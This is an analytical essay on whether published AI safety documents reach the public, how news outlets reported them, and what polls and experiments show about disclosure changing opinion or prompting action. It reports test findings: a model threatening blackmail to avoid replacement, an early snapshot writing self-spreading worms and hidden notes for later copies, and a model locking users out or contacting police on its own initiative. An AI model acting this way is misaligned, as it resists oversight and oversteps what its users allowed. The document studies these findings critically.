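*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey that showed 2,187 registered voters a list of company names and asked which ones they had heard of. Of these voters, 96% said they had heard of Google, 74% of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. Recognising a name on a list is one of the easiest tests of knowledge. Few respondents seem to have guessed, since only 1.8% ticked Moros, a company the researchers had invented.

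Other polls found similar results. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT and 51% of Claude. The survey listed Claude as "Claude (Anthropic)", so people who knew only the company could tick it too. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports that 50% of adults were not familiar with Anthropic's chief executive and another 24% had neither a favourable nor an unfavourable view of him.

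Recognition is also uneven. Alvarez and colleagues found that people with a postgraduate degree were 26 percentage points more likely to have heard of Anthropic than people with no education beyond high school. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of it, and men about 12 points more likely than women. Any readership of the company's documents among voters is probably at least as uneven.

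These polls are an imperfect guide to what people know about the documents' contents. Someone may remember that an AI tried to blackmail an engineer without knowing whose AI it was, or use Claude every day without having heard of a system card. Asking people about particular findings would be better. The little evidence of that kind is discouraging, since few focus group participants had heard of the Hugging Face breach.

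In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults answered questions aloud, which gives a better idea of what people already know. Most had little to say about the six companies they were asked about because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. Those with opinions talked about ethical conduct, privacy and profit. Several praised Anthropic for its stance on military and surveillance uses of its models, which had led to a public dispute with the US government. When asked about an incident in which xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of women and children on a huge scale, 13% said they had never heard of it. The true share was probably higher, because the question described the incident and people could express disgust without mentioning that they hadn't known about it.

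A poll that Axios (2026) published in May ranked Anthropic 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands. About half of adults had not heard of the company, so its ranking must depend heavily on the other half. The *Slingshot* answers suggest that those people formed their view from a political fight, and there is no sign that system cards had much influence.

### The blackmail test, from page 28 to the headlines

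A few findings do reach the public, and the blackmail test is the best example. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the engineer's affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values. The rate was higher when the replacement seemed to have different values. Earlier models made the threat less often, but still in a noticeable share of runs.

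The card also contains several qualifications:

- The testers had instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.
- They had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.
- Given other options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.
- Extreme actions of this kind were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model, though more common than in earlier ones.
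- Anthropic judged that its concerns about the model's behaviour did not add up to a major new risk.

A reader could be forgiven for thinking that 84% and "rare" contradict each other. They fit together once the risk is split in two:

chance of blackmail in use = chance that such a situation arises × chance of blackmail in that situation

The 84% estimates the second factor, for a situation that testers built to provoke the behaviour. Anthropic gave no number for the first factor, but wrote that the behaviour did not seem to reflect a tendency in ordinary contexts. It acknowledged, however, that people would probably give this model more powerful tools than its predecessors had, which could raise the risk somewhat.

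News outlets reported the test immediately. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* mentioned that the emails were fictional and gave the length of the card, but left out both the instruction about long-term goals and the forced choice. It reported that the model attempted blackmail "on multiple occasions" after starting with less drastic efforts, which suggests that the model turns to blackmail when pleading fails. Anthropic had written that the model prefers to plead when it has a choice, and that it resorted to blackmail in a scenario designed to remove that choice.

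Fortune published its story the next morning. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, first said that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced". But further down she explained the instruction and the two options, quoted Anthropic on the model's preference for ethical means, and called the test "highly contrived".

| Detail in the card | Axios | Nolan in Fortune |
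| --- | --- | --- |
| Fictional set-up | Yes ("fictional emails") | Yes |
| Instruction to consider long-term consequences | No | Yes |
| Only two options | No | Yes |
| Blackmail in 84% of runs | "On multiple occasions" | "In most of these scenarios" |
| Preference for ethical means | Only as "less drastic efforts" | Yes |
| Extreme actions rare in the finished model | No | No |
| No major new risk, in Anthropic's judgement | No, but quotes executives defending the model's safety | No |

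Leaving out Anthropic's opinion of its own product's safety is defensible, since that is the part of the card a reporter has most reason to distrust. The omission of the forced choice matters more, because it is a fact about the experiment that readers need in order to interpret the result. Someone who read all of Nolan's article would have had a fair idea of the test. Someone who read all of the Axios article would have known that it was a test but would probably have overestimated how readily the model turns to blackmail. People who saw only the Fortune headline might have believed that a real engineer had had an affair.

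Axios also cut an important qualification from a quotation. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models, had studied an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and seen it try to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Axios quoted the sentence listing these attempts but left out the last clause, where Apollo added that the attempts would probably not have worked in practice. Axios did report that Apollo had tested an early version and had advised against releasing it.

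Anthropic wrote that many of its most concerning findings involved models obeying harmful instructions, but neither outlet's headline was about this. It reported that early versions had readily planned terrorist attacks when asked, and considered the problem largely solved after further training, which included restoring a dataset it had accidentally omitted. Nolan gave the problem a short paragraph and Axios left it out. Neither mentioned that the finished model, if told to take initiative and shown serious wrongdoing by its users, would frequently lock them out of systems or email the press and the police.

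### Who reads on other people's behalf

Reporters, like other intermediaries, find the passage that matters in a long document, put it into ordinary language, sometimes check it against other evidence, and bring it to people who would never open the original. They also decide what other people don't hear about. Reporters have to work quickly, but a developer may revise a card months after release. Anthropic corrected some test figures in the Claude Opus 4 card that September, and few readers of the May coverage are likely to have gone back to check.

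Outside evaluators know the most and often see the model before the public does. Anthropic hired Apollo, gave it an early snapshot and published its summary, including the advice not to deploy that snapshot inside or outside the company. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but people learned of Apollo's advice from a document that Anthropic wrote. An evaluator whose findings reach the public this way depends on its client's willingness to publish bad news.

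Campaign groups have a strong motive to read closely, because a broken promise or a missing test is useful to them, though the same motive may lead them to exaggerate. Some people were certainly checking whether companies published their cards on time in 2025, since Nolan noted that Google and OpenAI had drawn criticism for late or missing ones.

Investors have less reason to read an AI company's system card than its accounts, because the dangerous abilities listed in the card affect profits only if they lead to lawsuits, lost customers or new rules. Investors who expect strict regulation or a costly accident have more reason to read the card.

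AI tools that summarise documents could reduce the effort of reading them, because anyone can now give a chatbot 120 pages and get an answer in seconds. The lack of structure that *Blueprints of Trust* criticises matters less here, since a chatbot can read a PDF, though it still hampers automatic comparison of many cards. But summaries only help people who know the documents exist, and the answer depends partly on the question. Someone who asks for the most alarming result will get the blackmail test, perhaps without mention of the forced choice, while someone who asks whether the model is safe may get the company's reassuring conclusion. If the chatbot comes from the developer that wrote the card, the reader has one more reason to check the original.

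### Are a few expert readers enough?

The public's ignorance of these documents may not matter, since company accounts also have their influence through a small number of analysts. On this view, it would be enough for a few dozen capable people to read each system card, and polls about name recognition measure the wrong thing.

Most people would be better served by a short, accurate account from someone who has read a system card than by reading about its virology tests themselves. But financial analysts discipline companies because they can sell the shares, and most expert readers of system cards have no similar power. A corporate buyer can withhold a contract, and a regulator may be able to open an investigation. A researcher, campaigner or reporter can do little except tell other people, so their influence depends heavily on whether those people listen and how they understand what they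 hear.

Apollo's experience shows that expertise alone gives an evaluator limited influence. Its researchers had early access and the skill to use it, and they clearly advised Anthropic not to release the snapshot they tested. Anthropic kept training the model and released a later version, but it said its own staff had already seen largely the same problems in the snapshot, so it is hard to say how much difference Apollo made. If Anthropic had released the snapshot anyway, Apollo could not have stopped it, and its best remaining option would probably have been to go to officials or the press.

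Experts are also limited by what companies write down. If a card leaves out an incident or a test, even many skilled readers may learn nothing about it unless they have another source.

Low public awareness matters least when findings reach officials directly. The blackmail finding came up in Congress even though about half of registered voters still did not recognise Anthropic's name in March 2026. But low awareness is a serious problem for anyone who expects voters to demand safeguards because of what the documents contain. Those voters don't have to read a system card, but they do have to hear about the finding, and enough about its conditions to react to the real result.

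## Public opinion: whether the information changes minds

The argument for publishing depends on findings changing the views of voters who hear about and understand them. A voter might change sides (the direction of her opinion), feel more strongly about the side she was already on (its strength), or come to care more about the issue relative to others (its salience). Pollsters use different questions to measure each of these, and most opinion research on AI measures only direction.

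### Direction, strength and salience

The direction, strength and salience of an opinion can change independently. Someone who reads the blackmail story might go from mildly to strongly favouring regulation and still vote based on petrol prices.

Most Americans already agree with campaigners for stricter AI rules. In June and July 2026, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 58% said too little.

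In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In every country, the average respondent agreed that AI requires regulation. When asked to choose between pairs of hypothetical policies, people chose those that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Respondents who thought AI was risky favoured safety more strongly, but this correlation doesn't show that teaching people about the risks would increase their support for safety, because a cautious temperament could explain both views.

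Most Americans don't hold extreme views about AI's effect on society, and those who do are mostly pessimists. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 17% of Americans called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

AI does worst on salience. In late August 2026, a month after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults to name the most important problem facing the country. The economy, unemployment and jobs came first with 22%. AI had no separate category in the results, and "other" answers totaled 7%. Some people worried about AI may have answered "jobs", but few Americans seem to have considered AI the country's main problem. Two months later, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*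 that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staffers picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% picked AI or data centers, while 93% picked inflation and the cost of living.

AI looks more important in the November exit polls. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, but voters could name any number of major factors, and roughly nine in ten named government corruption. Asked for the single most important issue, voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). Data centers are also an awkward proxy for AI safety, because people who didn't want one nearby were worried about the environment and resources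 in CBS's earlier polling. Still, voters who thought AI did more harm than good were also the ones who opposed data centers, so the two issues are connected.

Most people already want rules for AI, so a safety document that only persuades more people to want them adds to an existing majority. Politicians might notice if the document made AI matter more to the people who already want rules. Unfortunately, the experiments mostly measure which side people take rather than how much they care about the issue.

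### What the experiments changed

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which members of the public read a real system card, risk report or incident report from a leading AI developer and then gave their views on policy. Bracamonte and colleagues' test of short and long model cards comes fairly close, but it was about trust in the AI. The other experiments used headlines or short texts, usually written by the researchers.

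Very short texts do little to change opinions about AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave some Americans one positive or negative sentence about AI, with or without pictures. The negative sentence warned that AI could "spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it, 59% among people who read the positive sentence and 58% among people who read neither.

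Longer texts have more effect on opinion. In May 2024, researchers gave American adults either one of two invented news articles, each a little over 400 words long, or a one-sentence definition of AI. One article described how AI would bring better diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other described the dangers of AI in the same areas. The analysis covered 829 people who read about benefits, 877 who read about risks and 1,330 in the control group, who read only the definition.

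On a scale from 1 to 7, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and their support for developing it by 0.67. It raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. The article on benefits raised expectations by 0.40 and support for development by 0.24, but had no clear effect on views about regulation.

The researchers in this experiment removed readers who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, but they couldn't screen the control group this way because it had no article. The remaining readers were therefore probably more patient, on average, than the control group, which may account for some of the measured difference.

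Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern on a different subject. They randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups: two read that AI saves energy, two read that it uses as much energy as whole countries, and the fifth read nothing. Within each pair, one group's text came from a scientist and the other's from a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100 and, on a scale of the same length, how likely they were to support stricter environmental rules for AI companies.

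The two experiments used different scales, so the table also gives each change as a share of the full length of its scale.

| Text | Change in beliefs about AI's effects | Change in support for regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article on AI's risks, 2024 | −0.80 (13%) | +0.21 (3.5%) |
| Article on AI's benefits, 2024 | +0.40 (7%) | No clear effect |
| AI uses a lot of energy, 2025 | −29.4 (15%) | +5.4 (2.7%) |
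| AI saves energy, 2025 | +20.5 (10%) | −4.2 (2.1%), not statistically significant |

In both experiments, the negative text changed beliefs about four or five times as much as it changed support for regulation. The evidence for the effect on support for regulation in the 2025 experiment is also weaker than it looks. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of the effect, so they used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.027. The more common two-sided test would double that to 0.054, just over the usual threshold of 0.05.

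One possible reason beliefs moved so much further than policy views is that many people already supported regulation, which left less room for change. That can't be the whole explanation, because the control group in the 2025 experiment averaged about 42 on a scale that goes up to 100. It may matter more that neither text was mainly about what a government could do. A reader can accept that AI uses a lot of electricity without concluding that a new rule is the answer. If that is the reason, a system card has the same problem, because it describes a model's dangers and the company's safeguards but usually gives readers little reason to connect them with legislation.

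In the 2025 experiment, people who read any of the four texts also rated themselves about 4 to 5 points out of 100 lower than the control group did on how informed they were about AI and the environment. Learning one fact apparently made them aware of how much else they didn't know. A long technical document might well have the same effect, and it is hard to guess whether an unsettled reader would demand action or leave the matter to experts.

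### Which risks, and who is warning

State disclosure laws are mainly about catastrophic risk, and some critics fear that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in 2025 in three experiments with 10,800 people. As Neuroscience News reported, participants saw headlines about catastrophic risks, about AI's immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, treats this as evidence against distraction in individuals. It adds that talk of catastrophe could still distract institutions, since funding and regulators' attention are limited.

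Catastrophe is nevertheless a hard subject to campaign on. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's result, because a headline about extinction can raise concern and still motivate people less than one about their children. But the laws require companies to publish assessments of the kind of risk that seems to motivate the public least.

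In the energy experiment, the scientist's and the journalist's texts had nearly the same effects. It would be a mistake to extend this result to safety documentation, where a developer describes the dangers of its own product. Some readers will believe the developer because it is speaking against its own interest, while others will suspect it of advertising how powerful the product is, a suspicion that a scientist or journalist would raise less.

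An experiment on real documents wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could give one group Anthropic's own passage on the blackmail test, a second group a version without the forced choice, and a third group an unrelated text. They could name the company in some copies and an outside evaluator in others. They could then ask people about regulation and have them rank AI among other issues, both immediately and a month later. They would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups on a question that splits people roughly in half. Organisations that already commission AI polls could easily afford this.

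### The Hugging Face story in focus groups

The closest thing to a test of a real incident comes from Engagious, a firm that was looking for persuasive arguments. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they followed a script to show how they felt about each part of it.

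The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face break-in. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible, and several people mentioned films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

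A real event would plausibly persuade sceptics better than an executive's prediction. A conservative who distrusts Altman can dismiss his forecast more easily than a break-in that has already happened. If so, incident reports could change minds more effectively than documents about what a model might do.

The focus groups are weak evidence for this, though. They were small, and nobody in August heard the old script for comparison. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script. It had replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. In the new script, Engagious also acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, which alone might have disarmed some sceptics. Another two weeks of AI news had passed, too. Engagious assesses the change only qualitatively.

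The firm also wanted to find persuasive arguments for safety rules. It tested an optimistic script too and judged many of its arguments weak, but someone hired to promote AI might have written a better script.

The July participants also supported all six policies that Engagious put to them, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation" in general, and some liberals in August doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. So the break-in story changed how plausible people found catastrophic risk, but it was not needed to win their support for the policies. It might have made the issue matter more to them, but a focus group can't establish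 that because the moderator chooses the topic.

Participants also heard Engagious's version of the break-in, after agreeing to sit and listen, and were not given OpenAI's incident report. This doesn't invalidate the results, because most people would only ever hear about such a report from an intermediary, but it means the groups tested a well-told story about an incident rather than the document.

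### The same question, asked again

If publication were already changing opinion on a large scale, the change might show up in repeated polls. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 39% of Americans in a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was introduced in March. The increase came after the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation, which may have contributed to it.

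But the rise is small enough to be chance. A poll's published margin of error applies to a single percentage. The difference between two polls has a larger margin, because both contain sampling error:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. For shares of 36% and 39%, with about that many respondents in each poll, the margin is 3.8 percentage points, so the true change could be between a fall of about 1 point and a rise of about 7. If opinion had not moved, two such polls would differ by three points or more about one time in eight. Reuters and Ipsos would have needed about 2,000 people in each poll for a three-point change to be statistically significant.

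Opinion may still have changed in September. The two polls are too imprecise to distinguish a real three-point rise from no change, and a rise of that size would be politically interesting.

The Annenberg surveys are better at detecting change because the researchers asked mostly the same people the same questions each time. They interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times.

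| Opinion | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% | 39% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Opposes new data centers in own area | 49% | 61% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

General views of AI and of regulation hardly changed, while opposition to local data centers rose 12 points. Annenberg Public Policy Center researchers found similar results when they calculated how much each person's answers had changed.

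The last interviews took place on 19 July, two days before OpenAI published its report on the break-in, so these surveys cannot measure that report's effect. They do show that American opinion on an AI issue can change a lot in four months. If a company had published an alarming report in May, a campaigner could have attributed the 12-point change to it.

Individual answers were less steady than the totals. The correlation between people's answers in the two surveys was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country, where 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Plenty of people evidently changed their answers in both directions, as one would expect if many had no firm opinion. Such people may be easy to persuade, but it may be just as easy to change their minds back.

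Over a longer period, the trend in opinion depends on the starting year. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. That rise returned the share to about its 2023 level of 40%, which predates most of the safety documents discussed here.

Among people aged 18 to 29, by contrast, the share who saw more harm than good in AI was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The increase is probably real, but no evidence connects it with safety documentation. In the same survey, the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 points in a year, and people starting their careers are likely to worry about work without reading a system card.

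### Similar questions are not a trend

Much of the writing about public opinion on AI treats polls that asked different questions as a single trend. In September 2026, 39% of Americans told Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society. A few weeks later, 57% said AI was bad for society in an ABC/Washington Post poll, which Ipsos also conducted. On one graph, these figures would look like an 18-point rise in a month.

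The two polls offered different answer options, which explains much of the gap between their results. In September, only 11% called AI's effect positive, and half of respondents weren't sure or gave no answer. In October, nearly everybody took a side, and 42% said AI was good for society. If opinion had not changed between the polls, the people without a clear view in September would have added about 31 points to "good" and 18 points to "bad", which means they leaned towards AI, contrary to what a reader of the September headline would have guessed.

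Questions about disaster are even easier to misuse:

- In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).
- In August 2025, 67% said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).
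- In October 2026, 33% saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, according to the ABC/Washington Post poll.

These figures can't help show whether three years of published safety findings made people more afraid of AI, because they come from different questions. The first, worded "could threaten", was only about whether a threat is possible. The second was about uncontrollable consequences, which need not be fatal, and the third was about a high risk of extinction, a much stronger claim than either. In that order, the figures seem to show fear rising slightly and then falling by half, but a person could give the worried answer to the first two questions and not the third without changing her mind.

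### From the people reached to the whole country

An experiment measures the effect on people who have read something, and a national poll includes everyone who hasn't. A simple calculation links the two:

national shift = share of people reached × average change among those reached

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of adults hear about a finding in a system card, and that support for stricter rules among them rises from 60% to 70%. Ten points is a large effect for a single piece of news, but it would shift national opinion by only half a point (0.05 × 10). For a change that small to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, a pollster would need about 75,000 respondents before the news and as many after it. An ordinary poll of 1,200 people could not detect it, so polls that show no change don't prove that the documents fail to persuade the people they reach.

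The same calculation, run backwards, suggests that safety documents are an unlikely cause of the three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos polls, assuming the rise was real. If a finding that reached 5% of adults had caused it, opinion among those adults would have had to move by 60 points, which is absurd. News with a wide audience is a much more plausible cause. According to The Straits Times, 69% of people in the September poll had been following the leading AI companies' calls for slower development and closer oversight. An average shift of a little over four points in that group would account for the whole rise.

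Opposing shifts can cancel out in the formula's average. If a document alarms half of its readers and reassures the other half equally, the national shift is zero, even though every reader changed their mind. The people who hear about a finding are also more likely than the general public to follow AI news already and to have settled views, so they may move less than the volunteers in an experiment. And experimenters usually measure opinion within minutes. If half of the effect wears off in a month, the half-point shift in the example becomes a quarter of a point.

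Accounts that reach more people generally contain less detail. Suppose again that 5% of adults read a full account of a finding and move by ten points, but another 40% see only a headline and move by two. The first group adds 0.5 points to the national shift and the second adds 0.8. With numbers like these, public opinion would depend more on the headline than on anything the company wrote in the document, including the qualifications.

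## Mobilisation: whether informed people act

Mobilisation means organised action by people outside government, such as protest, litigation, campaigning or voting on the issue. It usually takes more time than telling a pollster that AI needs stricter rules. Writing to a senator takes an evening, a march takes a day, and a lawsuit can take years, so a country can have widespread concern but very little mobilisation. In February 2026, when most Americans already wanted more regulation of AI, about 300 people attended a protest in London by PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on extinction risk. It was the group's biggest protest up to then.

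Concern and action don't reliably rise together. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people, AI chatbots tried to change participants' attitudes and to get them to act, for example by signing real petitions or giving to charity. The chatbots raised petition signing by as much as 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that larger changes in attitude went with larger effects on action. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change or an AI-written letter from someone living in the future. The letters made parents feel more for future generations, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to an environmental charity. In another climate experiment, which its researchers described in Scientific American, gloomy messages made people more likely to spread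 the word but less willing to put effort into a task that led to tree planting. An alarming passage in a system card might likewise be widely shared without leading many people to write to Congress.

Political scientists have a standard explanation for why worried people stay at home. A person acts if

p × b + d > c

where p is the chance that her action decides the outcome, b is what that outcome is worth to her, d is whatever she gets from taking part, and c is the cost in time and money. As an invented example, suppose that avoiding an AI disaster is worth $100,000 to her and that her letter has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. Then p × b is ten cents. A report that convinces her the danger is twice as bad adds another ten cents, which doesn't pay for the stamp. Most of those who do act must be acting for d, which includes anger, loyalty and the company of friends. Safety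 documentation mainly gives people information about b, the part of the formula that matters least when p is tiny.

### Telling people about their schools and clinics

Most tests of whether information makes people act took place in poor countries, where researchers could give facts about a school or clinic to some villages and not to others.

In early 2011, volunteers from Uwezo, an East African education project, tested children aged 6 to 16 in reading and arithmetic at their homes in rural Kenya. They gave parents the results on the spot, along with suggestions for improving their children's learning. Because the project had picked villages and households at random, *Does Information Lead to More Active Citizenship?* (Lieberman, Posner and Tsai, 2014) could compare parents who had received a visit with similar parents who had not, using 550 households in 26 villages. The visits had no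 discernible effect on whether parents pressed the school for improvements, helped with learning at home or got involved in community affairs.

Lieberman and colleagues then listed the conditions that had to hold for the visits to succeed. Parents had to understand the results and change their beliefs because of them. They had to care about schooling more than about other problems, think it was their job to fix it, and know how. They also had to expect the authorities to respond and other parents to join in, and there had to be something they could do that they weren't already doing. One missing condition may be enough to prevent any action. The researchers drew up the list to explain why the visits failed, so it is a set of plausible explanations more than a tested theory.

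A Ugandan experiment that began in 2004 had a far more encouraging result. The economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson surveyed patients and clinics about waiting times, missing drugs, unofficial charges and the quality of care. They turned the answers into a score card for each community, which compared its clinic with others and with government standards. In randomly chosen communities, residents and health workers met to discuss the card and agreed on a plan for who would do what. A year later, deaths of children under five were 33% lower in those communities than in the comparison group, use of outpatient services was 20% higher, and staff were absent less often. The programme cost about $3 per household.

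This was the opening example in Kosack and Fung (2014), in *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*, the best-known review of such experiments. (Fung is the co-author of *Full Disclosure*.) They found 66 studies of transparency in developing countries and public services, and concentrated on the 16 that were experiments. Eleven reported a positive effect, mostly on health or education. Kosack and Fung sorted the experiments by how much opposition the users of a service faced:

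| Situation | Experiments | Successes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users could choose another provider | 2 | 2 | School report cards in Pakistan |
| Providers seemed unwilling to improve, and citizens dealt with them directly | 10 | 6 | Clinic score cards in Uganda |
| Providers seemed unwilling, but officials above them were willing | 3 | 3 | Newspaper reports on school funds in Uganda |
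| Neither providers nor officials seemed willing | 1 | 0 | Time stamps for nurses in India |

The figure of 11 successes out of 16 overstates how often publishing information mobilises people, because it includes other kinds of response. In Pakistan, report cards raised test scores and cut private school fees by 21% because parents could compare schools and move their children, and schools knew it. Parents didn't have to organise. AI customers can also switch providers, but switching doesn't protect them from a catastrophe.

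The newspaper campaign in Uganda is the clearest case of people acting collectively on what they learned. The papers reported how much money each school was entitled to and how much had arrived. About half of the schools did not get their full grant, and 47% of those complained or protested to someone who could act on the complaint or pass it on. Less money went missing, and test scores rose.

All three experiments with willing officials succeeded, which suggests that willing officials help a great deal, but with so few experiments this could easily be luck. In 13 experiments, users couldn't go elsewhere and citizens, officials or both were pushing for change. Nine of these succeeded. If those nine successes had been distributed at random among the 13, all three experiments with willing officials would have succeeded 29% of the time. Kosack and Fung also had to judge from the published studies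 how willing everyone was, and they don't present their scheme as a way of predicting results.

The Ugandan score cards are now much weaker evidence than they were. Pia Raffler, Doug Parkerson and Daniel Posner ran a trial closely modelled on Björkman and Svensson's but covering several times as many health centres. Patients were somewhat more satisfied and treatment got slightly better. But the score cards and meetings did not reduce child deaths or bring more people to the clinics, and the researchers found no sign that residents' monitoring had improved treatment. The larger trial is the better guide. Even if the original Ugandan result no longer counts as a success, ten out of 16 remain, but that result had persuaded many people that information could save lives by getting citizens to act.

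### Voters and auditors

Individual experiments on informing voters have had widely different results, even though voting is where information should be most likely to lead to action, since it takes little effort and election officials tell everyone when and where to do it. Slum dwellers in Delhi who received report cards on their politicians before an election turned out in greater numbers and chose better performers. Ugandan voters who received similar cards on members of parliament did not change their votes. In Mexico, according to *Breaking the Clientelistic Voting Equilibrium*, news of corruption sometimes turned voters against the challengers as well as the incumbents. Someone who learns that one AI company has been careless may similarly conclude that all of them are and that there is none to support.

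These results vary so much that people can pick the study they like. A project called Metaketa I was designed to prevent that. Independent teams planned seven trials in six countries, gave voters nonpartisan information about how their politicians had performed, and agreed on a joint analysis before seeing any data. The trial in India fell through. Across the other six, the information had no overall effect on how people voted or whether they voted. This is stronger evidence than any of the separate studies because the teams had promised to report the pooled result whatever it was.

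The main evidence on the other side comes from Brazil. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money, and publishing the findings. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared mayors with similar levels of corruption whose audits were published before or after the 2004 local elections. Publication before the election reduced corrupt mayors' chances of re-election, especially in places with a local radio station.

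Because the lottery decided which towns were audited early, the timing of a report was unrelated to how angry voters already were, which makes the Brazilian result credible. It likely differs from Metaketa I for two reasons. The Brazilian information came from federal auditors who had examined the town's books, whereas the Metaketa trials mostly relied on leaflets, videos or meetings organised by outsiders. Radio also reaches a whole town at once. Unlike someone reading a leaflet or a PDF on a company's website, a voter who hears about missing school money on the radio knows that her neighbours have heard it too, so she can more easily believe that a vote against the mayor won't be wasted.

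### Why some information led to action

In the Brazilian towns and the Ugandan newspaper campaign, the information identified who was at fault, such as a mayor who had misspent money or a district office that had kept a school's grant. In Kenya, by contrast, a child's poor reading score could be the fault of the teacher, the ministry, the parents or nobody. Kosack and Fung found this pattern more generally. All but one of the experiments that gave people information about inputs, such as teacher attendance, succeeded. Most of those that covered outputs, such as test scores, failed unless parents could choose another school. The failed experiments also gave people information only about how a service was performing, never about what they were entitled to, and all but one gave no comparison with other places.

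Most of the information in a system card is closer to the Kenyan reading scores. The result of the blackmail test is an output, and a reader can't tell from it whether anyone at the company did something wrong, or whether a rival's model would have done better. A skipped test or a broken promise would be easier to act on. The state laws let people compare a company's conduct with its own safety framework, but a framework the company wrote for itself is a weak substitute for a right.

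People also need a way to act. Ugandan schools could complain to a district or national official, and Brazilians could vote for or against the mayor. The timing of OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in was reasonably good, fifteen weeks before the midterm elections, but no candidate was responsible for the break-in and few campaigned on it. Timing alone doesn't get people to act, since the Metaketa trials also took place before elections.

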